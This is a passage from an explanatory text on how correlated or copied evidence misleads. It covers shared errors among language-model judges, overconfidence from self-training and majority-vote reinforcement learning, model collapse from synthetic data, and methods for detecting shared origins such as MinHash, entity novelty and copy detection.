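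In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong in 282 of the 4,264 cases they had in common, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 such cases. Both models were consistently wrong in 159 of the 282.

A panel of models can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had judgements from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human judgement as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

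The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time.

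Choosing less similar models helps only a little if each of them is often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate would help much more, reducing it from 9.8% to 4.2% with the correlation still at 0.36.

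Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They used two methods to read the models' judgements from internal activity instead of written answers. With one method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the other method, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so mixing families gave no advantage.

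They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y" for two different numbers. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The test therefore gives a minimum for the amount of shared error, which can be zero for models that never contradict themselves.

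If every model in a collection gets a question wrong, no rule that chooses among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happened with 67 models. On the open-ended tasks, such as mathematics and coding, predictions based on the correlation between pairs of models underestimated the rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together.

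On multiple-choice questions the rate was close to zero, even for GPQA questions that every model had answered incorrectly when it had to write its own answer. This may be weak evidence of what the models know, because with four options and 67 models, at least one is likely to choose the right answer by luck. A vote would still have to select that model's answer over the others.

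## Models trained on their own outputs

A model's outputs can be used as data. Suppose a researcher estimates the average height of a city's adults by measuring 100 of them. If heights have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is σ/√100 = 0.1σ. The researcher then fits a normal distribution to the 100 heights, draws 900 artificial heights from it, and averages all 1,000.

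Software that treats all 1,000 heights as observations gives a standard error of σ/√1,000 = 0.032σ. But the artificial heights cluster around the average of the real ones, so they share whatever error that average has. They also add a little random error of their own. The true variance of the combined average is

σ²/100 + (900/1,000)² × σ²/900 = 0.0109σ²

The true standard error is therefore 0.104σ, slightly larger than it would be without the artificial heights, and the stated 95% interval contains the true average only about 45% of the time.

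| Artificial heights added | Stated standard error | True standard error | How often the stated 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100σ | 0.100σ | 95% |
| 100 | 0.071σ | 0.112σ | 78% |
| 900 | 0.032σ | 0.104σ | 45% |
| 9,900 | 0.010σ | 0.100σ | 15% |

Artificial data still has good uses. For example, a hospital might release artificial patient records to protect patients' privacy. If an analyst has only m artificial records from a model fitted to n real ones, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of at least √(1 + m/n). In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) used census data to test multiplying the standard error by this factor. They repeatedly took 5,000 real people's records, generated 5,000 artificial records from them, and estimated the average age in the census.

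With a conventional statistical generator, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 83.5% of the time, almost exactly what the formula predicts when m = n. The correction raised this to 95.0%. With a neural network as the generator, the intervals contained the true value 12.2% of the time, and the correction raised this to 13.2%. The formula assumes that the generator's errors shrink with more data as fast as those of an ordinary estimate, but the neural network's errors shrank more slowly.

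### When self-training makes a model more confident

Self-training means training a model on its own answers. These answers contain no new observations, so they don't justify greater confidence. If the answers are exact samples from the model, training on them doesn't make it more confident on average.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Training on an A raises the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on a B lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.7. The average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, because B appears less often but has a proportionally larger effect each time.

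The same holds for any number of answers. If the model gives answer y a probability of p(y), the average gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Any particular batch of samples will still push the model somewhere at random, but not consistently towards more confidence.

A consistent increase must therefore come from a departure from exact sampling. One is low-temperature sampling, which raises the odds between answers to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the odds of A rise from 2.33 to 5.44, as they would if a reader counted one 70% report twice. A model that learned these samples perfectly would answer A 84% of the time, and 97% after a second round. Other departures are training on the same sample more than once, keeping only the answers the model is most confident in, and replacing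 every answer with the majority's.

### Five rounds of self-training

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured these effects in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. The researchers tested every version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

The study distinguished the overall level of the model's confidence, which a single temperature setting can correct afterwards, from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

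The original model was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%, so any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated the original model first and used the same temperature for the later versions.

After five rounds, accuracy (56.7%) and discrimination (0.704, down from 0.711) had barely changed, but average confidence was now 4.9 percentage points higher than accuracy. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

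The training loop departed from exact sampling by using each answer twice and by sampling with top-p, a common setting that excludes the least likely words at each step. Under this setting, when one word had a probability of at least 95%, the model always chose it. That happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five rounds, so the training answers became less varied as the model became more confident.

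Sumit and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's predictions on its own answers to find out how much each departure mattered. Entropy is high when the predictions are spread over many words. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the entropy from one round to the next. Turning off top-p raised this to 85.6%, and using each answer once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, the model kept 100.3%, as expected from the zero-gradient argument, but they ran that version only once.

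They also tested several remedies that other researchers had proposed, mostly for preventing models from deteriorating.

| Change to the training | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 | 0.704 |
| Use each answer once | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Ignore words predicted with over 90% confidence | −1.9 | 0.714 |
| Reward the model for spreading its predictions | 0.0 | 0.715 |
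| Give confidently predicted words less weight | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Use two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Replace half the answers with reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 |
| Keep only the more confident half of the answers | +4.6 | 0.725 |

The first three remedies kept the model close to calibrated but did not significantly improve discrimination. The next two improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Adding reference answers, a standard defence against deterioration, made it the most underconfident. Keeping only the confident answers left the model about as overconfident as applying no remedy, whereas keeping a random half brought the calibration gap to −0.3 points. This comparison used only one run of the filter.

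No single remedy improved both calibration and discrimination, but a combination did. In each round, the researchers chose the temperature that made the average entropy of the model's predictions on the test questions match that of the calibrated original, which doesn't require the correct answers. Adding this step to the remedy that gave confident words less weight reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved when they used the correct answers to choose the temperature. Discrimination was still much better than after standard self-training.

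Matching the original entropy makes sense here because the model had learned almost nothing new, so its overall confidence should not have changed. It would be less appropriate if training had also made the model more accurate. The differences between remedies are small and come from one small model, usually with three runs per remedy.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also use self-consistency voting to train a model, as well as to choose its answers. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without needing the correct answers. A program samples several of the model's answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. It rewards the samples that gave that answer, adjusts the model to make such samples more likely, and repeats the process.

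He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how much one round can change the model. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the current version, and β is the weight of that penalty. The best the model can do under this reward is to multiply the odds of the majority answer:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × e^(1/β)

Suppose β = 0.5, so the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and the model's favourite answer to a question is wrong.

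| Rounds | Odds of the wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 11.1 | 92% |
| 2 | 82 | 99% |
| 3 | 605 | 99.8% |

In practice each round moves only part of the way, so the process is slower. But the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(1/β) in place of the likelihood ratio, so a full round has the same effect as a new report that is 7.4 times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, even though the model has only given its usual answer again. The factory manager who grew surer by going over the same three reasons made the same mistake.

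As with voting at answer time, taking more samples can't correct a wrong majority; it only makes the vote less likely to miss the model's usual answer by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that changes the model more cautiously when the vote is close, to reduce the harm from such misses. The method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't protect against a wrong answer that wins by a large margin.

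When two answers start out almost equally common, luck can decide which one the model becomes certain of. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Race Is Decided Early!* with eight samples per step, and the answer that started slightly behind won in 30% of runs. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. A few early samples can therefore make a model almost certain of an answer, when another run could have made it just as certain of a different one.

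### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Majority-vote training still often makes models more accurate. It raised the average accuracy of seven models on five benchmarks by 20.4 percentage points in *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026). *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that rewards answers the model's intermediate reasoning steps already favour. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% after training on the correct answers.

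Some of these gains may come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Another reason, reported in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), is that each training step combines many questions, which all change the same weights. In typical batches, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. One wrong vote therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on other questions push the model in the same direction.

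They describe each wrong vote's effect on the weights as a vector. If a batch contains B such vectors with a typical length of s and an average similarity of ρ, then

(length of their sum)² = B × s² × [1 + ρ(B−1)]

The bracketed expression also appears in the formula for the effective number of reports. The useful part of the change grows in proportion to B. When ρ is zero, the combined error grows only as √B, so the useful part soon outweighs it. When ρ is positive, the error eventually grows in proportion to B too, and larger batches stop helping.

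Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of a set of correct rewards. They measured the similarity between the average direction of training and the correct direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they reversed a random 20% of the rewards, the similarity was still about 1. When they chose the 20% by a common rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by the same rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

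The errors from majority voting were as unrelated to one another as random errors, so training on some questions could correct the model's answers to others. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on correct answers still worked better than majority-vote training. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy when voting over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after majority-vote training and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. The full training runs were short and used only one model.

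### Longer training and collapse

Accuracy often falls in longer training runs. He et al. trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. It collapsed sooner when they took more samples per question.

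The reward can't prevent this, because it measures only agreement. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that answered "0" to every mathematics problem would receive the full reward.

When he and colleagues trained models for 600 steps, those trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became unanimous on these wrong answers but still improved on two other mathematics tests.

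They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and they found that its overall predictions did change less. Another likely reason is that common training methods compare each sample's reward with the group's average, so a question stops having any effect once all its samples agree and get the same reward. This may also explain why the small sets did no harm, although the model saw each problem hundreds of times. Wilson and colleagues had expected this repetition to be a problem, because the same errors could accumulate.

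Evidence from outside the vote can break the cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool. A calculation that shows an answer is wrong doesn't become less reliable as the model grows more confident. In a study by He et al., a model checked its own solutions to puzzles about combining numbers to reach a target. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution, and in this test the model kept improving.

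### Overconfidence after training on checked answers

Training on externally checked answers can also make a model overconfident without counting any evidence twice. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence on a competition test rose from 0.88 to over 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

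Here each check provides real information about the training problem, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If a problem has several correct solutions, a model can get the highest reward by always giving the same one. It can then be just as certain on new problems, including those it gets wrong.

Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer and rewarded it separately for how accurate that confidence was. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and the accuracy of the answers improved as much as with ordinary training.

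### Shrinking variety and lost tails

"Collapse" has a second meaning. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each new model trains on the output of the one before, outputs become less varied and rare content disappears. Researchers call this model collapse.

The simplest example is a normal distribution. Suppose someone fits it to n real observations by the usual maximum-likelihood method, draws n artificial observations from the result, fits a new distribution to those alone, and continues in this way. Each fit measures the spread around its own sample's average, which makes the spread slightly too small. Each fit also gets the average slightly wrong, and the next one starts from that error. After t fits,

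average variance of the model = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

variance of the error in its mean = σ² × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]

| Fits, with n = 100 | Standard deviation of the model | Typical error in its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995σ | 0.10σ |
| 10 | 0.95σ | 0.31σ |
| 100 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| 500 | 0.08σ | 1.00σ |

The standard deviations in the table are square roots of the model's average variance. That variance and the variance of the error in the model's mean always add up to σ², so as the first falls, the second rises by the same amount. By the hundredth fit, the model describes a much narrower population that is probably centered in the wrong place.

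Rare items can vanish sooner. If a word makes up one in a thousand words, a sample of 1,000 words will leave it out 37% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will then never produce the word. On average, the word's frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, which is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, but once it reaches zero, it stays there. *Position* (2026) argues that this is a particular danger for dialects and small languages, which are already rare in training data.

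In these examples, artificial data replaces the real data completely. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding each new batch of artificial data to it. The normal distribution shows why this helps. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that the spread is known and only the mean has to be estimated. The second batch makes up half the data, the third a third, and so on, so each new batch has less effect on the mean than the last. The variance of the error is then

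(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The variance of the estimate never exceeds 1.645σ²/n, however many batches there are, so the standard error is at most 1.28 times what it was with the real data alone. If each batch replaced the last, the variance would grow by σ²/n every time, without limit.

Keeping the real data limits how much the artificial data worsen the estimate, but the artificial data still aren't evidence. With 100 real observations and nine artificial batches of 100, the true standard error is 0.124σ, while the usual formula for 1,000 observations gives 0.032σ. The stated 95% interval therefore contains the true value only 38% of the time. This is worse than in the example with 900 artificial heights because most of the batches also pass on errors from earlier ones.

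### The debate over mixed data

More recent papers mostly agree that replacing all the real data is harmful but disagree about mixing real and artificial data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a simple model collapses under full replacement and finds that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also says collapse is inevitable without real data, but adds that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving.

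These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between getting worse and ceasing to improve. Suppose 0.1% of a dataset comes from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation, σ. The average of the whole dataset is then wrong by 0.001σ, however large the dataset is. With more than about a million observations, this error is larger than the random error, so collecting more of the same mixture hardly helps.

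*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on artificial text did not necessarily make language models worse, and that the right kind and proportion could help considerably. Training on textbook-style artificial text showed some signs of collapse. The effects of many rounds could differ from those of one, but developers also choose and filter their artificial data, which the simplest theories leave out.

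### Model-written text on the web

Developers can also train on model outputs without meaning to, because they collect much of their training text from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains such text, using 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Programs that detect AI-written text make many mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and corrected for their errors. They estimated the rate of false alarms partly from pages that predate modern chatbots.

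An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest connections to other well-connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local groups, and 11.6% on the most connected ones. It was also higher in English than in other languages, so the concern about small languages is more that they have little human text than that they now contain a lot of AI text.

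These figures don't show how many pages repeat old information. A restaurant's new menu adds information even if a chatbot polished the wording, while a page whose facts all come from a chatbot's memory adds none but still enters the archive as a separate document. Suppose a model has learned the wrong founding date for a town, and fifty people publish articles based on its answers. The next model may then train on fifty more documents with the wrong date, and search systems can retrieve them too. The same loop occurs when an AI agent saves its conclusions and later finds them in its own memory, except that with the published articles, nobody has a record of where the copies came from.

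### Using a model's labels without counting them as observations

A model's outputs can make an estimate more precise if they draw on new information about the world. Suppose the researcher from the first example has measured 100 people and has photographs of 900 others, from which an AI model can estimate their heights. Unlike the 900 artificial heights, each of these estimates is about a real person.

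The estimates may still be wrong, so the researcher shouldn't count them as measurements. Prediction-powered inference, which Tan and Zrnic (2026) describe in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, uses the small measured sample to correct them. The researcher also runs the model on photographs of the 100 measured people and calculates

estimate = average prediction for the 900 + average of (real height − predicted height) for the 100

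If the model makes everyone 3 cm too tall, the second term subtracts 3 cm. Both terms have some random error, and the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the predictions)/900 + (variance of the prediction errors)/100

Suppose the predictions account for 75% of the variance in height. The variance of the estimate is then 0.75σ²/900 + 0.25σ²/100 = σ²/300, so the 100 measurements and 900 photographs give an estimate as precise as one from 300 measurements, not 1,000. Even with unlimited photographs, the estimate would be no more precise than one from 400 measurements, because the researcher can estimate the model's errors from only 100 people.

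The calculation assumes that both groups are random samples of the same population. The method can make the estimate worse if the predictions are poor, because the prediction errors may then vary more than the heights themselves.

Sometimes there are no real observations at all for the question of interest. Some social scientists, for example, have language models answer surveys in place of people. Tan and Zrnic propose using earlier surveys that have both real and simulated answers to find out how far apart the two usually are. They then widen the interval from the new simulated survey accordingly. In the simplest version, if the stated interval is [L, U] and Δ is a gap that few of the earlier surveys exceeded, the new interval is

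[L − Δ, U + Δ]

If the original interval has a 5% chance of missing the model's own average answer, and the new gap has a 10% chance of exceeding Δ, the widened interval will contain the real average at least 85% of the time. (The full method also corrects for having a limited number of earlier surveys.)

One test of widening the intervals used a survey in which Americans rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100, with 33 comparisons from an earlier round. The uncorrected intervals were much too narrow and missed the real averages, while the widened ones contained them about as often as they should.

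The guarantee depends on the new question being similar to the old ones. If public opinion has changed in a way the model doesn't know about, the old gaps may be too small. Adding simulated respondents can't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer. Tan and Zrnic describe another method, which limits the number of simulated respondents for this reason. It uses earlier questions to find how many can be counted before the intervals become too narrow, and treats the model as equivalent to that number of real people.

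## How to tell whether evidence shares an origin

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which reports were copies because they had made the copies themselves. Outside such experiments, a reader usually has only the reports and must work out which ones came from the same source. This isn't always possible from the reports alone.

### The limit on what reports can reveal

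In the earlier example, a claim starts at even odds and each report is right 70% of the time. Two reports in favour raise its probability to 0.845 if they are independent but only to 0.70 if one is a copy of the other, even though the reader sees the same two reports in both cases.

Bara uses this example to prove a general limit. Let p be the reliability of each report. The correct probability is p if the second report is a copy, and p²/[p² + (1−p)²] if it is independent. A rule that takes only the reports and their reliability as input gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. The answer with the smallest possible worst-case error lies halfway between the two correct probabilities, and is wrong in each case by half the gap:

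unavoidable error = p(1−p)(2p−1)/(2[p² + (1−p)²])

At p = 0.7, the unavoidable error is 0.072. Picking the answer at random does not reduce it, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. The unavoidable error grows with the number of reports. Ten copies still give a probability of 0.70, while ten independent reports give 0.9998, so any rule is off by at least 0.15 in one case.

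A reader who knows how common copying is can at least be right on average. If half of all second reports are copies, two agreeing reports give a probability of

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.753

Over many such claims, 75.3% would turn out true, so this reader is calibrated. But the 75.3% estimate is 5 points too high when the second report is a copy and 9 points too low when it is independent. The reader also had to learn the rate of copying from a source other than the two reports.

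Every method of detecting a shared origin requires some outside knowledge. Text matching, for example, assumes that people writing separately rarely choose the same long runs of words.

### Matching text

Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, measured the similarity of two texts by breaking each into overlapping runs of words and calculating

resemblance = (number of runs in both texts)/(number of runs in either text)

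"A rose is a rose is a rose" contains three different two-word runs. "A rose is a flower which is a rose" contains the same three and three others, so the sentences share 3 of 6 runs, a resemblance of 0.5. Practical systems use longer runs because unrelated texts share many short ones.

Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection, since 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs. MinHash, a method that grew out of Broder's work, reduces each text to a short list of numbers. To get each number, a program puts all possible runs of words in a random order and records which of the text's runs comes first.

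Every run that appears in either of two texts is equally likely to come first in the random order. The program records the same run for both texts exactly when the run that comes first is in both, so the chance of a match equals the resemblance.

Repeating this with many random orders gives an estimate of the resemblance. Metales and colleagues used 64 orders for their news articles, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 when the resemblance is 0.6. The program can then look up texts whose lists partly match, without comparing every pair.

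In an early test on more than 30 million web pages, Broder's method, MinHash, put 12.3 million of them into groups of near-copies. Metales and colleagues tested it on 200 news articles that they edited as a newspaper might edit an agency story, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30%. MinHash linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. Three language models then rewrote the same articles, keeping the facts, and MinHash linked none of the 600 rewrites. The typical resemblance to the original was 0.81 for the edited reprints but at most 0.06 for the rewrites.

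Resemblance can also be low when a long article includes the whole of a short one. If a newspaper adds 800 words to a 200-word agency story, the resemblance is only about 0.2. Broder's second measure, containment, is the share of one text's runs that also appear in the other, and it would be 1 for the agency story here.

Matching text is good evidence of a shared origin once standard text such as login pages has been removed, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence of separate origins. If a program sorts twenty articles into five groups, we can reasonably conclude that they come from at most about five separate sources, but not that five sources confirm the story.

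### Looking for new names and numbers

A rewrite changes the wording but usually keeps the names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately will probably speak to different witnesses and find other details. Metales and colleagues therefore measured what they call entity novelty:

novelty = (names, numbers and quotations in the later report but not the earlier one)/(all those in the later report)

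If a later report has ten such items and eight of them are in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The researchers treated a report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4.

The comparison group for the machine rewrites was 100 pairs of articles in which two outlets had reported the same event independently. A randomly chosen rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report 98–99% of the time, depending on the rewriting model. Flagging articles with novelty below 0.4 caught 81–91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports. A standard comparison of word frequencies that gives rare words more weight separated the two groups about as well.

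The method did much worse on articles that people had rewritten. In another 63 pairs, both articles came from the same source, such as a press release, but were worded differently. Only 11 of these pairs (17%) fell below the threshold, because journalists who rework a press release usually add new names and figures. Text matching was better at separating these pairs from independent reports, because some of the pairs still shared long passages.

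If a report is equally likely to be independent or a machine rewrite, a novelty score above the threshold lowers the probability that it is a rewrite from 50% to about 8%, because 9% of one model's rewrites score that high, compared with 99% of independent reports. If the alternative is a journalist's reworking of the same press release, the probability falls only to about 45%. High novelty is therefore good evidence against a simple machine rewrite but almost no evidence that the reporting was independent.

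Someone can also disguise a copy by adding invented details. When the researchers had a model add three or four to each rewrite, the share of rewrites caught fell from 91% to 74%. The method also ignores what a report says about the names in it, so it can't distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the same minister denied it.

Even a small percentage of missed copies can matter, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. The researchers made ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the method missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, the method would have missed at least one rewrite for 46% of the articles. It did so for only 15%, because some articles were much harder than others, which made the misses correlated.

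### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity, the cosine score that search systems use to match passages to a question, measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It can link reworded copies that have no words in common, but it can also give a high score to independent reports by two reporters who saw the same fire.

Bara tested whether wording or origin has more effect on this score. A language model read memos about 200 invented companies and wrote four reports on each company. In one condition, all four reports came from the same memo. In the other, each came from a different memo. Bara then replaced the explanation in each report with a stock one, chosen without regard to the report's contents. The four stock explanations were either worded alike or written in different vocabulary. A program then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were, and each group was supposed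 to represent one source.

Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while increasing the number of memos from one to four shifted it by only 0.040, which could easily be chance. The different wording alone made the program count one memo as several sources, and the coverage of its 95% intervals fell by 12.5 percentage points.

Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. At every possible threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs that were worded alike but came from different memos, or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs that were worded differently but came from the same memo.

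This test was deliberately hard. No program that read only the stock explanations could have succeeded, because they contained no information about the memos. The test shows that wording can make this method fail completely, but not how often that happens in practice.

Embeddings did better on the news articles. In 87–97% of comparisons, depending on the embedding model, a rewrite was more similar to its original than an independent report was. But the margins were small, with typical similarity scores of 0.89–0.98 for rewrites and 0.84–0.94 for independent reports. For articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source, the rate fell to 61–76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

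A high score is therefore evidence that two reports say much the same thing. Turning it into a probability of copying would require checking the scores against labelled pairs of the same kind.

### Shared mistakes

When two sources make the same unusual mistake, that suggests they share an origin. There are usually many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so independent sources rarely make the same unusual mistake. Teachers who suspect copying look at the wrong answers for this reason, since two good students will agree on the right ones anyway.

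In 2009 Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a calculation. Suppose each source is wrong a fraction ε of the time, there are n equally likely wrong answers to each question, and a copier copies a fraction c of its answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is cε + (1−c)ε²/n. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio in favour of copying:

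ratio for a shared wrong answer = cn/ε + (1−c)

ratio for a shared right answer = c/(1−ε) + (1−c)

ratio for different answers = 1−c

The researchers used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 in a test on online bookshops. With these values, the ratio is about 400 for a shared wrong answer, 1.2 for a shared right answer and 0.2 for a different answer. One shared wrong answer is about as strong evidence of a shared origin as 33 shared right answers together.

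Suppose two shops list authors for the same ten books, and the prior probability that one copies from the other is 20%. If they give the same correct authors for nine books and differ on the tenth, the probability of copying is still about 21%. If one of the nine shared answers is wrong, the probability rises to about 99%.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a vote among the sources may not identify them if some sources copied from others. The researchers therefore estimate which sources copied, give copied answers less weight in the vote, use the result to decide which answers are wrong, and repeat.

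Five databases of researchers' employers illustrate this. Two of the databases had copied from a third, and an ordinary vote gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. At first the method also assigned an 87% probability of copying to two independent databases, because they agreed on three answers. After it identified those answers as correct, the probability fell to 18%. The probability stayed high for the databases that shared mistakes, and the vote then gave the right employer for four of the five researchers.

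The bookshop data covered 877 shops and 1,263 computer-science books. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 71% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Also allowing for each shop's accuracy | 87% |
| Also allowing for similar spellings | 89% |

The full method flagged likely copying in 508 of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common. Nobody checked whether those shops had really copied, so the test shows that the method improved the answers but not that it identified the copiers correctly. The shops that seemed to have the most copiers were not especially reliable, and a vote among the top ten was right only 58% of the time.

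Shared mistakes can also indicate who copied from whom. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava explained in *Data Fusion* (2015) that copied answers are about as accurate as their source. If a shop is usually right about the books that only it lists but often wrong about those it shares with a second shop, it probably copied the shared listings from the second shop. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a 2009 paper on dependence between sources, proposes the same test for those that copy only some of their data.

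Looking for shared mistakes doesn't reveal copying when the original is accurate, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes, because there are no mistakes to copy. A dishonest source can therefore avoid detection by being accurate about everything except the false answer it wants accepted. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues with 25 other sources, even 1,000 crude copiers, whose answers were wrong half the time, couldn't get one false answer accepted. But a group of four succeeded when one of them was right about everything else and the other three copied 80% of its answers and picked the rest at random.

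A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when many people make it independently. For example, many people might give the same out-of-date address without consulting one another. Language models are unusually prone to making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one of the tests described earlier, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If independent wrong answers match 60% of the time instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake falls from about 400 to about 7.

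Shared mistakes show that the sources' errors are correlated, which is a reason to count the sources as fewer than they appear. This is true whether the cause is copying, similar training data or a badly worded question.

### Records of where evidence came from

A provenance record can show a shared origin directly. It is usually a derivation graph, a diagram with a point for each observation, document, model and report, and an arrow from each to whatever was made from it. Following the arrows backwards from a report leads to its original sources.

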